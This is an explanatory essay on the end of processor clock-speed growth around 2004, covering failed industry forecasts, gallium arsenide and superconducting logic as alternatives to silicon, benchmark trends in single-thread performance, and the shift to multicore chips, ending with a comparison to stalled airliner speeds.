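In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, which was designed for high clock speeds. That October it also dropped a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Intel turned to chips with two or more cores. Its 2006 Core design descended from the older Pentium III family and did more work in each cycle. Core chips made on the 65-nanometre process ran at up to 3.0 GHz, although Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 made on the same process. Intel chose the slower clock because it used power more efficiently.

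This retreat helps explain why clock frequency stayed flat for so long. Gates were still getting faster, but designers were putting more gate delays back into each cycle, and the two changes largely cancelled out. Danowitz and colleagues observe that the new designs took some time to match the clock frequencies of the old ones.

### Whether anyone saw it coming

Dennard himself pointed out the flaw in his 1974 paper, noting that leakage below the threshold would not scale with everything else. In 1995, he and two IBM colleagues, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi, published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They predicted that leakage would remain fairly manageable until then, which proved remarkably accurate.

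In their 1999 roadmap, the industry's planners also warned of a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems with no known manufacturable solution that could block further shrinking by 2005. Two years later, they thought the industry might reach it as early as 2003.

Yet the forecasts of clock frequency from those same years were far too optimistic. In December 2000 Intel told the technology press that the processors it expected to sell by 2005 would run at 10 GHz on less than 1 volt, as Shimpi (2000) reported in *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes*. Only a much lower voltage would have made 10 GHz practical. In February 2002 Intel described part of a processor that had reached 10 GHz at room temperature. Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. But the test showed only that a small circuit could run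 that fast in a laboratory, not that anyone could cool a whole chip made of such circuits.

In a 2001 paper, Gelsinger calculated that processors would soon consume impossible amounts of power if existing trends continued. He concluded that "business as usual" would not work and recommended putting several processors on one chip. But he also predicted that the processor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz. Desktop chips in 2010 still ran below 4 GHz.

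His reason for confidence appears earlier in the same paper. In 1989 he and his colleagues had extrapolated twenty years of data and predicted that the processor of 2000 would run at over 250 MHz, which seemed bold at the time. The Pentium 4 launched at six times that speed. Their forecast of 50 million transistors was closer to the Pentium 4's actual 42 million. Intel's engineers had just learned that caution about clock frequency was a mistake, and they had seen the industry escape a power crisis before. When chips were overheating in the 1980s, chipmakers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit invented in 1963, and cut power consumption about tenfold. This time no comparable replacement was ready, as Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* had pointed out in 1995.

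The roadmap's figures were just as high. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces the 2001 edition's values for on-chip clock frequency: 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Kurzweil then used roadmap figures as evidence for the trend itself. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts processor clock speed from 1976 to 2016. According to the source note for *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, every point from 2001 onwards comes from the roadmap's 2002 update. More than a third of the period charted therefore relied on the industry's plan, and the actual trend had already stalled by the time the book appeared.

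In the planners' partial defence, they described such figures as targets, and the roadmap's tables marked where the industry still lacked a solution. An ambitious target can help suppliers decide what to work on even if the industry misses it. But the foreword to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) states that the document "predicts the main trends" over the next 15 years, so outsiders had reason to read the figures as forecasts.

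Until the 2005 edition, the planners assumed that clocks would rise with transistor speed, at about 17% a year. They had already accepted that cycles would stop getting shorter, but they did not cite the limit on power as a reason until 2007, three years after the stall. They then cut the projected growth to about 8% a year, starting from 4.7 GHz. That was still too high, since it implied about 15 GHz by 2022, when Intel's fastest mainstream desktop chip peaked at 5.8 GHz.

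One projection in Kahng's slides came closer. It is a scenario from the roadmap's 2000 update, labelled "without innovation", in which clock frequency doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Frequency rises from 0.6 GHz in 1999 to 4.8 GHz in 2014, when desktop chips ran at between 4 and 5 GHz. The match was partly luck, since the scenario gives only 1.7 GHz for 2005, less than half the true figure. The scenario also shows that the planners could imagine a long slowdown, though they presented it as what would happen if engineers stopped innovating.

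A researcher who later searched the roadmaps and technical literature found many warnings that clock frequency growth might stall between 2003 and 2005, but nobody who had predicted that it would. He couldn't obtain the 1990s editions of the roadmap, so he may have missed someone. Engineers understood the obstacle and roughly when they would reach it, but they couldn't know whether somebody would find a way around it, as had happened so often before. When he asked Dennard about the failed projections, Dennard replied that betting against Moore's Law had often been a losing game.

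## Faster switching devices that did not replace silicon

One possible way around the power limit was to build processors from something other than ordinary silicon transistors. Long before 2004, engineers had two candidates: gallium arsenide, another semiconductor, and superconducting switches. A supercomputer built with gallium arsenide had a faster clock than any of its silicon rivals, and superconducting switches had run at 770 GHz in a laboratory, about 200 times the Pentium 4's top speed. Researchers later added many low-voltage and magnetic devices to the candidates. None has restarted the growth in clock frequency.

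### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

Electrons accelerate several times more readily in gallium arsenide than in silicon, so a gallium arsenide transistor can switch faster at the same voltage. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose the material for his Cray-3. Cray Research began work on the machine in 1985, but decided in 1989 that it was too risky to keep funding and spun the project off as a new company, Cray Computer Corporation.

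Gallium arsenide is much harder to work with than silicon. Silicon grows a stable oxide when heated, which chipmakers used as the transistor's insulating layer. Gallium arsenide has no comparable oxide. It is also brittle, and positive charges move through it slowly, which makes it hard to build an equivalent of silicon's low-power CMOS circuits. Gallium arsenide chips therefore held far fewer gates, and signals lost time travelling between chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section*, Cray had to invest in the company that made the chips, and the Cray-3 was difficult to manufacture.

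The Cray-3's first customer, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, cancelled its $30 million order in December 1991 after Cray's company missed a deadline for tests. It instead bought a C-90, a silicon machine from Cray Research, at a similar price. By then the Cray-3 had cost more than $200 million. In the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*, the consultant Gary Smaby said that customers used to wait for a late Cray machine because nobody else could match its performance, but they now had alternatives. He also didn't think the Cray-3 looked better than the C-90.

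*CCC Cray-3*, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), describes the only Cray-3 that reached an outside user. NCAR received it on loan in May 1993. It had four processors running at 480 MHz, the fastest clock of any supercomputer then available, and drew 90 kilowatts. Cray's company filed for bankruptcy in March 1995, and NCAR returned the machine.

The Cray-3 was on sale but never competitive at scale, so it reached only the second grade of availability. Its lead in clock frequency was gone by the end of the 1990s, when Intel's desktop chips ran at 600 MHz.

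Even if gallium arsenide chips had been cheaper, they would have had the same voltage problem as silicon, because their transistors leak current in the same way. Their faster electrons could have given a one-off gain in speed but couldn't have restarted Dennard scaling.

### How superconducting logic works

Superconducting logic uses a different kind of switch, the Josephson junction, which consists of two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator. Engineers connect junctions into superconducting loops. The magnetic flux through such a loop comes only in whole multiples of a fixed amount, the flux quantum $\Phi_0$. When the current through a junction exceeds a critical value $I_c$, the junction lets one quantum through and produces a brief voltage pulse. The area under the pulse is always the same:

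$$\int V\,dt = \Phi_0 \approx 2.07\ \text{mV·ps}.$$

A pulse that averages half a millivolt lasts about four picoseconds. A pulse arriving between two ticks of the clock represents a 1, and no pulse represents a 0. Each switching event uses about $I_c\Phi_0$ of energy, the critical current times the magnetic flux quantum. With a critical current of 0.1 milliamps, this is $2 \times 10^{-19}$ joules. *Superconducting Digital Electronics* (Yoshikawa, 2025) puts the figure for CMOS at around $10^{-16}$ joules, several hundred times as much.

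A 1999 paper reported the 770 GHz record for a toggle flip-flop, a small circuit that sends out one pulse for every two it receives. It doesn't run a program, fetch data or keep in step with a clock. Larger circuits are much slower, and complex superconducting logic had reached about 60 GHz by 2005.

*High-Performance Cryogenic Computing Using Superconductor Single Flux Quantum Logic* (Ishida, 2021) describes an 8-bit superconducting processor that runs at 50 GHz but completes only 333 million instructions per second, or one every 150 clock cycles. One reason is that it handles data one bit at a time, which keeps the circuit small and its timing easier to manage. Ishida built a 4-bit prototype that processes all the bits of a number together, and it ran correctly at 32 GHz on 6.5 milliwatts.

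### Stalls, cooling and memory

Almost every superconducting gate stores its result until a clock pulse arrives, so each gate can serve as a pipeline stage. This allows very fast clocks, but it also creates pipelines with hundreds of stages. When an instruction needs a result that isn't ready, the pipeline has to wait, which engineers call a pipeline stall. In Ishida's model, the average time per instruction is

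$$T = t_o + \frac{t_p}{p} + \gamma h\,(t_p + t_o\,p),$$

where $p$ is the number of stages, $t_p$ the total gate delay along the pipeline and $t_o$ the overhead of each stage. The fraction of instructions that cause a stall is $h$, and $\gamma$ is the average length of a stall as a fraction of the time an instruction takes to pass through the pipeline.

Ishida takes $t_o = 4$ and $t_p = 755$ picoseconds, projected for junctions about a third as wide as those in his chips. With 377 stages and no stalls, an instruction takes 4 + 2 = 6 picoseconds, which is 63 times as fast as the silicon processor he uses for comparison. If half of all instructions cause a stall and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the best design has only about 60 stages. An instruction then takes 4 + 13 + 50 = 67 picoseconds, which is 5.7 times as fast as the silicon processor.

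Ishida proposes to hide the stalls by interleaving many independent sequences of instructions, called threads, so the next stage always has work. This raises total output but doesn't make any one program faster. If 377 threads shared the ideal pipeline equally, each would complete about 0.44 billion instructions per second, while the silicon processor in the model completes up to 2.66 billion.

Cooling takes back much of the energy saving. The circuits work at about 4 kelvin, and thermodynamics sets a minimum price for removing heat at that temperature. In a room at 300 K, even a perfect refrigerator needs

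$$\frac{300 - 4.2}{4.2} \approx 70$$

watts of power for every watt of heat. Real ones need far more. A Japanese proposal of 2004 for a superconducting supercomputer allowed 12 megawatts of refrigeration to remove 18 kilowatts of heat, or 667 watts per watt. At that ratio, most of the energy advantage over CMOS disappears.

A well-designed machine may keep some advantage. Ishida estimates that a 64-bit version of his processor would be up to 7.8 times as energy-efficient as a comparable silicon model, with cooling included. His design for an AI accelerator would be 23 times as fast as a silicon one but only 1.2 times as efficient. Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that a newer device, a superconducting memory bit, switches using about five times the least energy physics allows, but that refrigeration considerably shrinks its claimed million-fold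 advantage over today's chips.

Memory is a harder problem than cooling. Superconducting memory cells are large, and the tiny pulses cannot easily drive the long lines that connect them. The biggest working Josephson memory that Ishida found held about 4,000 bits. An 8-bit processor that researchers ran at 60 GHz in 2023 had 256 bits of memory. Designers can use ordinary silicon memory instead, but a 50 GHz processor might then wait thousands of cycles for data from a distant chip.

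### The plan for a 50 GHz processor

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which uses supercomputers for codebreaking, took superconducting logic seriously as soon as silicon clock speeds stalled. The NSA's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005), written by an expert panel, judged the technology ready for heavy investment. The semiconductor industry's roadmap had rated superconducting logic the most mature alternative to silicon. The assessment proposed spending $372–437 million over five years to produce a million-gate, 50 GHz processor by 2010.

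According to the covering letter, there were "no significant outstanding research issues", although the panel also called memory the technology's traditional "Achilles heel". FLUX-1, an American 8-bit processor with 63,107 junctions, had already given reason for caution about larger chips. It was meant to run at 20 GHz. Its builders got a one-bit section to work but had not demonstrated a complete working chip when the project ended in 2002.

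The panel warned that private companies had no financial reason to pay for the work and that it would not happen without government money. The amount needed was a small fraction of the price of a leading chip factory. But few buyers needed a computer that had to be kept at 4 kelvin, and the American industry was already shrinking. Northrop Grumman had suspended the country's most advanced superconducting chip line the year before.

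Twenty years later the processor still doesn't exist. At the panel's ratio of about ten junctions per gate, it would need around 10 million junctions, while the 60 GHz processor of 2023 has 11,000. *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics* (Holmes, 2026) reports that the largest superconducting logic circuit of any kind has nearly a million switches, and that large-scale uses need designs that can reach 100 million. Holmes, who leads the field's roadmap, lists more than twenty competing types of superconducting logic and says that researchers are still searching for a winning combination of properties.

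It's hard to know whether full funding would have changed the outcome. The NSA panel thought memory had suffered mainly from a lack of research, and researchers never got to test that view at the scale the panel proposed. But *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) still lists power delivery, wiring, density and the lack of a sufficiently dense memory as limits on scaling.

Much of the current research on superconducting electronics has moved to uses where silicon has a smaller lead, such as AI hardware and the control of quantum computers, which already need extreme cold. On 1 December 2026 the company Great Sky announced a partnership with the Belgian research centre imec to develop superconducting AI chips, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*. Specialised superconducting radio equipment has been on sale for years,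 but superconducting replacements for silicon processors remain at the laboratory stage.

### Low-voltage and magnetic devices

Other candidates are designed to use less energy. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of over it, so the switch can turn off more sharply than thermal energy allows in an ordinary transistor. This allows a lower supply voltage. Spin-based, or spintronic, devices store a bit in the direction of a magnet's field, which does not change when the power is turned off.

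In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2012), Intel researchers Nikonov and Young compared 13 candidate devices with the silicon transistors that the industry's roadmap projected for 2018. They gave every device a minimum feature size of 15 nanometres and used simple formulas to estimate its performance in three circuits, the largest of which adds two 32-bit numbers. They assumed that each device would work as intended, although some had never been built, and they expected their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two at best.

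If an adder has area $a$, delay $t$ and energy $E$ per addition, the number of additions per second per unit area is $1/(at)$, and the power density is $E/(at)$. Nikonov and Young capped the power density at 10 watts per square centimetre and slowed down any device that exceeded it:

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{1}{at} \times \min\left(1, \frac{10}{\text{power density}}\right).$$

The high-performance silicon adder would give off 46.5 watts per square centimetre at full speed, so the cap cuts its throughput from 18.8 to 4.0. These are the results for silicon and six of the candidates:

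| Device | Area (µm²) | Delay (ps) | Energy (fJ) | Capped throughput (10¹⁵ additions/s/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, high performance | 63.0 | 84 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Tunnelling transistor, two semiconductors | 84.0 | 138 | 0.59 | 8.64 |
| Tunnelling transistor, graphene ribbon | 84.0 | 331 | 0.23 | 3.60 |
| Graphene junction | 46.7 | 110 | 15.49 | 0.65 |
| Spin transistor | 63.0 | 282 | 3.20 | 3.13 |
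| Spin-wave device | 2.1 | 12,084 | 0.26 | 3.99 |
| Nanomagnetic logic | 1.0 | 38,400 | 1.24 | 2.51 |

None of the 13 candidates had a shorter delay than high-performance silicon. Six used less energy, and several magnetic devices took up much less space, but only one, a tunnelling transistor made from two semiconductors, had higher throughput than silicon when power density was capped. Nikonov and Young call the cap somewhat arbitrary, and silicon would have higher throughput if the cap were above about 21 watts per square centimetre.

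Pan and Naeemi (2017), in *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications*, repeated the benchmarking with newer designs and more realistic models. They dropped five of the original 13 devices because these were uncompetitive or little research on them continued. The tunnelling transistors did better than before, while the graphene junction did worse because a better model gave it a tenth of the previous contrast between on and off.

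Pan and Naeemi also tried dividing the adder into very short pipeline stages. Most of the electronic candidates and three magnetic ones then delivered more capped throughput than high-performance silicon. Like Ishida's interleaved threads, this helps when there are many additions to do but doesn't make any single addition faster. These devices could therefore make computing cheaper to run without raising the clock frequency. As replacements for silicon processors, the best of them have reached the laboratory grade, and those that exist only as concepts or simulations haven't reached it.

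### Why a fast switch doesn't make a fast computer

Nikonov and Young list conditions that a switch must meet before its speed matters. Its output must be strong enough to drive the next switch (a property called gain), signals must not travel backwards, and the switch must tolerate small variations in manufacturing. A flux-quantum pulse that has to leave the cold zone is too weak to drive silicon circuits directly. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (Mustafa and Köse, 2026) surveys the circuits that engineers have designed just to amplify such pulses.

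Wires limit the benefit of even a perfect switch. Pan and Naeemi cite earlier findings that wires account for more than half of the delay along a chip's slowest path. If the share is exactly half and new switches are $s$ times as fast, the whole path speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/s}.$$

If switching accounts for half of a circuit path's delay, switches ten times as fast make the path 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast switches only double its speed. Superconducting wires carry signals with almost no loss, but the signals still can't travel faster than light. At 50 GHz, a signal crosses only one or two millimetres of chip per cycle.

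Larger circuits need more reliable switches to achieve the same manufacturing yield. If each switch has a probability $q$ of being faulty, a chip with $n$ switches and no spares works with probability $(1-q)^n$. With one fault per 100,000 switches, 99% of circuits with 1,000 switches work, but only about one in 22,000 chips with a million switches does, so a process that can produce a working flip-flop in a laboratory can still be incapable of producing a processor.

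Engineers also need software to lay out and check designs too big to draw by hand. Superconducting logic got a complete set of such tools only through a US-funded project that ran from 2017 to 2022, while silicon designers had been refining theirs for decades. Silicon is hard to catch because sales of billions of chips pay for better factories and tools each year, while a newcomer has to develop its switches, memory, wiring and software together before it earns much.

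Kurzweil was reassured by the number of technologies that might succeed silicon. In late 2021 the writer Veedrac argued that computer hardware still had plenty of room to improve. Four years later he stood by his main argument but admitted that he had overestimated how much it helps to have ten possible solutions to one problem. He was thinking mainly of new kinds of memory, most of which had since produced little news, and he attributed his error to the very poor success rate of novel nanotechnologies. If ten candidates each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, but it falls to 18% if each has a 2% chance, and lower still if the same obstacle could stop several of them.

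## Why single-thread performance slowed but did not stop

No faster switch was ready to replace silicon, but designers still made processors complete more of a program in each clock cycle, so single-thread performance kept rising after clock frequency levelled off. Its growth slowed from about 52% a year to 23%, and later to between 3% and 17%, depending on the period, manufacturer and test.

A processor works through a program as a sequence of instructions, each a small step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Its speed depends on the clock frequency $f$, the average number of instructions it completes per cycle (IPC), and the number of instructions $N$ that the task needs:

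$$\text{performance} = \frac{f \times \text{IPC}}{N}.$$

This gives tasks per second, and its inverse is the running time. In one set of measurements, jia.je's *SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 GCC 16*, an Intel desktop chip from 2022 executed 21.96 trillion instructions at 5.52 GHz and averaged 2.6 per cycle. The run therefore took

$$\frac{21.96 \times 10^{12}}{5.52 \times 10^{9} \times 2.6} \approx 1{,}530 \text{ seconds}.$$

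Improving one factor can make another worse. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) gives an example from the 1980s, when chips with simple instructions (RISC) competed with chips that used more complex ones. The complex chips needed only about 75% as many instructions per program but five or six times as many cycles per instruction, so RISC chips were about four times as fast.

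### How SPEC scores track it

Most long-run figures for single-thread performance come from tests published by SPEC, a non-profit organisation founded in 1988. The integer part of the 2026 edition includes 14 programs for measuring single-thread performance, among them a chess engine, a Python interpreter and two compilers. Each program's score is its running time on a reference machine, a 2019 server, divided by its running time on the machine being tested. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios.

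Apple's M5 Pro, for example, ran the chess engine 11.9 times as fast as the reference machine and scored 7.64 overall, according to SPEC (2026). The Intel measurements above used the same 14 programs. The M5 Pro finished them in about 1,060 seconds and was 44% faster than the Intel chip, even though its clock was 17% slower. The two tests used different compilers, which affects the comparison somewhat.

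SPEC also publishes "speed" scores, but testers may spread that work over many cores. The single-thread measure is the "rate" score with one copy of each program running.

SPEC has replaced its programs several times since 1989, so anyone plotting a long trend has to convert scores between editions. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz and colleagues took machines with scores in two editions, calculated the ratio between each machine's scores, and used the geometric mean of the ratios as a conversion factor. In ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*, three machines scored 55–58% as high on the 2026 integer programs as on the 2017 ones, so multiplying a 2017 score by about 0.56 gives a rough 2026 equivalent.

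SPEC offers no formula for converting scores between editions and warns that the correlation between them is far from perfect. A 5% error in a conversion factor hardly matters when performance has risen a thousandfold, but it can hide a whole year of growth when performance is rising by only 3% or 4% a year.

### Growth by period

Hennessy and Patterson's textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019) joins the SPEC editions in this way and gives growth rates for both performance and clock frequency. Dividing performance growth by clock frequency growth gives the growth from everything except the clock.

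| Period | Performance, growth a year | Clock frequency, growth a year | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | under 15% | at least 6% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | almost 40% | about 9% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | under 2% | about 21% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | under 2% | about 10% |
| 2015 to about 2018 | 3.5% | under 2% | about 2% |

Other calculations give broadly similar rates. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, found a 28-fold gain between 1996 and 2004, or 52% a year, and a 4.6-fold gain over the next eight years, or 21% a year. The textbook appears to get one figure wrong. It states that by 2003 the faster growth had made processors about 25 times as fast as growth at 22% would have, but 17 years at the two rates gives a factor of 42. The 25 is probably left over from the previous edition, in which Hennessy and Patterson put the earlier growth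 rate at 25%.

Lower prices didn't make up for the slowdown. Thompson (2020) found that performance per dollar grew 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% a year from 2004 to 2008, and only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013.

On a logarithmic scale, rising clock speeds accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in single-thread performance between 1986 and 2003. To sustain that growth without faster clocks, the other sources of improvement would have had to increase their contribution from 9% a year to about 50%. They reached 21%, but there are reasons to think that some of that gain was temporary or not really single-thread progress.

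Part of the continued improvement was a one-time gain from abandoning the Pentium 4's very long pipeline. In Preshing's figures, a Core 2 Duo from July 2006 is 41% faster than a Pentium 4 from February 2004, although it runs at 1.87 GHz instead of 3.2 GHz, so it did about 2.4 times as much work per cycle.

Compilers also inflated the scores. A compiler translates a program into the processor's instructions, and since 2007 the fastest SPEC results have come from compilers that automatically split some of the work among cores. Danowitz and colleagues found that the score for one test program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware, because the program does nearly all its work in a single loop that later compilers could optimise. Single-thread performance therefore probably slowed more sharply after 2003 than the table shows.

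### Growth since the "end of the line"

Hennessy and Patterson's outlook for general-purpose processors in *A New Golden Age* now looks too pessimistic. They labelled the last period on their chart "End of the Line", with performance doubling only every 20 years, and thought it highly unlikely that designers could sustain significant growth. But PC Gamer's *Apple announces new M5 chip with double the per-core performance* reports that the M5, launched in late 2025, is about twice as fast as the 2020 M1 in single-thread tests, a gain of about 15% a year.

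Two private compilations of scores on another test, Geekbench 6, allow a longer comparison. *CPU performance end 2024* lists Apple's 2017 phone chip, the A11, at 1,049, and *CPU performance end 2025* lists its 2025 successor, the A19, at 3,600, a gain of almost 17% a year. About two-fifths of this growth came from raising the clock from 2.4 to 4.0 GHz, which was possible because phone chips had started far below desktop frequencies. The rest came mainly from doing more work per cycle. Notebookcheck, relaying figures that a user posted on X, reports that Apple's instructions per cycle rose 129% between 2016 and 2024, or 11% a year, much faster than Intel's or AMD's.

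Some of Apple's growth was catching up. The A11 was only about level with an Intel laptop chip from early 2014, which scored 1,040. The gain from that Intel chip to the M5, which scores 4,250, is a fairer measure of progress at the front of the field. It was 4.1-fold in almost twelve years, or 13% a year. At 52% a year, the gain would have been more than 130-fold. Intel's own laptop chips improved by only about 8% a year between 2014 and 2020.

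Apple leads the 2026 SPEC results. Its M5 Pro scored 7.64 on the one-copy integer test, while SPEC lists 5.97 for Arm's Cortex-X925 core and 5.00 for an AMD laptop chip with Zen 5 cores. In ServeTheHome's unofficial tests, Intel's Lion Cove core was almost level with Zen 5, and the Arm core was about 10% ahead of both. Differences in compilers and cooling make these gaps approximate, but Apple's lead over Intel and AMD appears to be around 50%.

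Single-thread performance is growing at perhaps a quarter of its old annual rate. The 3.5% annual growth of the late 2010s would have counted as a stall if it had lasted.

### More instructions per cycle

Once clock speeds stopped rising, the simplest way to raise instructions per cycle (IPC) was to make cores "wider", so that they could start more instructions in the same cycle. Width helps only if the processor can find enough instructions that are ready to run. Many have to wait for an earlier result, so modern cores run instructions out of order. They look ahead in the program, run whatever is ready, and then put the results back in sequence.

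Looking ahead is difficult because programs branch often. An instruction such as "if the balance is negative, go to step 40" determines what runs next, but the processor may need many cycles to evaluate the condition. It therefore predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it must discard the work done since the branch and take the other path.

Hennessy and Patterson describe a core with 15 pipeline stages that starts four instructions per cycle. It can have 60 instructions in progress, of which about 15 are branches. If it predicts each branch correctly with probability $a$, all 15 predictions are right with probability $a^{15}$. Keeping that at 90% requires

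$$a = 0.9^{1/15} \approx 99.3\%,$$

and few ordinary programs are that predictable. On an Intel Core i7, an average of 19% of instructions in the SPEC integer programs turned out to be wasted, and in the worst program 39%. Wider cores need even better prediction. With eight instructions per cycle there would be about 30 branches in progress, and the processor could afford only half as many errors per branch.

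Caches, small fast memories on the chip, reduce the time a core spends waiting for data, but enlarging them also brings diminishing returns. Danowitz and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the share of requests a cache fails to serve falls with the square root of its size, so a cache must be four times as large to halve that share. The Pentium 4 of early 2004 had a 1-megabyte second-level cache, while the M5 Pro's six fastest cores share 16 megabytes. Even if one core could use all 16 megabytes, the rule implies that the share would fall only to a quarter of its earlier level.

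Borkar and Chien report in *The Future of Microprocessors* that larger caches improved performance for less energy than more complex logic did, so designers gave them a growing share of the chip. But Gwennap (2021), in *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*, saw "only evolutionary change" in processor core design during the 2010s and wrote that the big advances came in specialised chips.

### Pollack's rule

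Pollack's rule, named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, summarises these diminishing returns. A core's performance grows only as the square root of its complexity, which engineers measure by its area or its number of transistors:

$$\text{performance} \propto \sqrt{\text{complexity}}.$$

A core with twice the area is about 1.4 times as fast. Two of the original cores take up the same area and can do twice the work of one, if the work divides evenly between them.

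Danowitz and colleagues used their processor database to test Pollack's rule, which says that a core's performance grows with the square root of its area. After adjusting for differences in transistor speed, they found that performance grew with area to the power of 0.46 and with transistor count to the power of 0.37, both below the rule's 0.5. By these fits, doubling a core's area makes it 38% faster, and doubling its transistors makes it 29% faster. To double its performance, designers need about 4.5 times the area or 6.5 times the transistors.

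The rule shows why wider cores and larger caches couldn't replace a rising clock. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and designers use them all for a single core, performance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ every two years, or 19% a year. With the measured exponent of 0.37, it grows by 14% a year. Both rates are far below 52%, and single-thread growth since 2003 has mostly been close to or below them.

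Before clock frequency stalled, a more complex core could add up to 40% to each generation's performance gain from faster transistors, according to Borkar and Chien. They calculated that enlarging a core from 25 million to 150 million transistors over ten years would yield only about a 2.5-fold performance gain from its design, while the industry expected chip performance to improve 30-fold in that time.

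### Itanium and speculative threads

Intel and Hewlett-Packard had a more radical plan for raising IPC. Out-of-order hardware repeatedly searches for independent instructions while a program runs. In the new design, the compiler would find them once, in advance, and pack them into wide bundles that the processor could execute together. This would simplify the hardware and free transistors for executing more instructions at once. The first such processor, Itanium, went on sale in 2001 as the intended successor to Intel's x86 family.

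Itanium worked well for scientific programs with regular calculations but struggled with ordinary integer programs. A compiler has to fix the order of instructions before it knows which way branches will go or which data will be in the cache. Fetching the same data may take a few cycles or hundreds. An out-of-order core can run other instructions during a slow fetch, but a fixed schedule has little room to adapt. Hennessy and Patterson quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth as saying that the compilers Itanium needed were "basically impossible to write".

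Buyers moved from 32-bit x86 to a 64-bit version that ran existing software, rather than wait for better compilers. Itanium was on sale for about two decades but never became competitive at scale in the general market. Signal-processing chips, which run small programs with more predictable branches, still use its method.

Speculative multithreading was meant to speed up a single sequential program by using several cores. The processor starts later parts of the program early on other cores, assuming they won't need results that aren't ready yet. If that assumption is wrong, it discards the work and runs that part again. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin proposed an influential design called Multiscalar in 1995, and Sun Microsystems planned a related technique for its Rock server processor, which never went on sale. No mainstream processor has adopted the method. Ordinary programs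 contain many dependencies that are hard to predict, and discarded work uses energy when power limits have constrained processor design since 2004.

### The turn to several cores

Chipmakers instead put several ordinary cores on each chip and left programmers to divide the work. Preshing recounts that the programmer Herb Sutter explained the consequences in late 2004 in his article *The Free Lunch Is Over*. Until then, most software had sped up whenever its users bought a new computer. After that, programmers would have to rewrite their programs to run on several cores at once to get the full benefit of new chips.

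Some work divides easily. A web server can handle each visitor's request on a different core, and a film studio can render each frame separately. But many programs contain steps that have to happen in order, and the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that these steps limit the gain. If a fraction $p$ of a program's running time can be divided evenly among $n$ cores, Amdahl's law gives the speedup as

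$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

Suppose 90% of a program can be divided. On 64 cores, it runs

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/64} \approx 8.8$$

times as fast as on one. With unlimited cores the gain would still be less than tenfold, because the remaining 10% takes as long as ever. Only a faster core can shorten it.

Combining Amdahl's law with Pollack's rule shows when several cores are the better use of a chip. Given room for $n$ small cores, a designer could instead build one large core that is $\sqrt{n}$ times as fast as a small one. The small cores finish a program sooner only if

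$$p > \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n}+1}.$$

On a chip with room for two cores, adding a core is the best choice only if at least 59% of a program's work can be divided between them. The threshold is 80% with room for 16 cores and 89% with room for 64. Each new generation of chips has more room, so the share of work that must be divisible keeps rising.

In recent server tests, doubling the number of cores increased the total work done much more than it sped up a single job. Supermicro tested AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 on SPEC's floating-point programs, which mostly simulate physical systems. A machine with two of these chips completed 2.0 times as much independent work as a machine with one. When all the cores worked on one program at a time, the second chip raised the score by only 33%. In ASUS's SPEC results for integer programs, going from 192 cores to 384 raised the score by just 13%. Limits on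 memory and communication between cores probably account for part of the shortfall, along with steps that can't be divided among cores.

Designers can combine large and small cores on one chip. Borkar and Chien compared ways to use 150 million transistors. If one large core has a throughput of 1, six large cores had a total of 6, thirty small ones had 13, and a mixture had 11. The mixture could still run a single thread at full speed. Many current chips follow this pattern, including the M5 Pro, which has six fast cores and twelve smaller ones. In ServeTheHome's tests, the small cores in an Intel laptop chip ran single programs about 80% as fast as its large ones, but those in Nvidia's GB10 managed only 45–50%. A program that can't be divided therefore needs one of the GB10's ten large cores to run at full speed.

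## Why airliners fly no faster than in 1960

Airliners stopped getting faster more than forty years before processors did. Cruise speed, the speed an aircraft holds between climb and descent, grew about 4.5% a year from the Douglas DC-3 of 1936, at about 330 km/h, to the Boeing 707 of 1958, at about 885 km/h. If that growth had continued, airliners would now cruise at about 18,000 km/h, but new long-haul jets cruise at about 900 km/h.

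| Airliner | Entered service | Typical cruise speed (km/h) | Mach number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 (propellers) | 1936 | 330 | – |
| Douglas DC-7C (propellers) | 1956 | 570 | – |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 885 | 0.83 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 900 | 0.85 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2,180 | 2.04 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 900 | 0.85 |
| Airbus A350 | 2015 | 900 | 0.85 |

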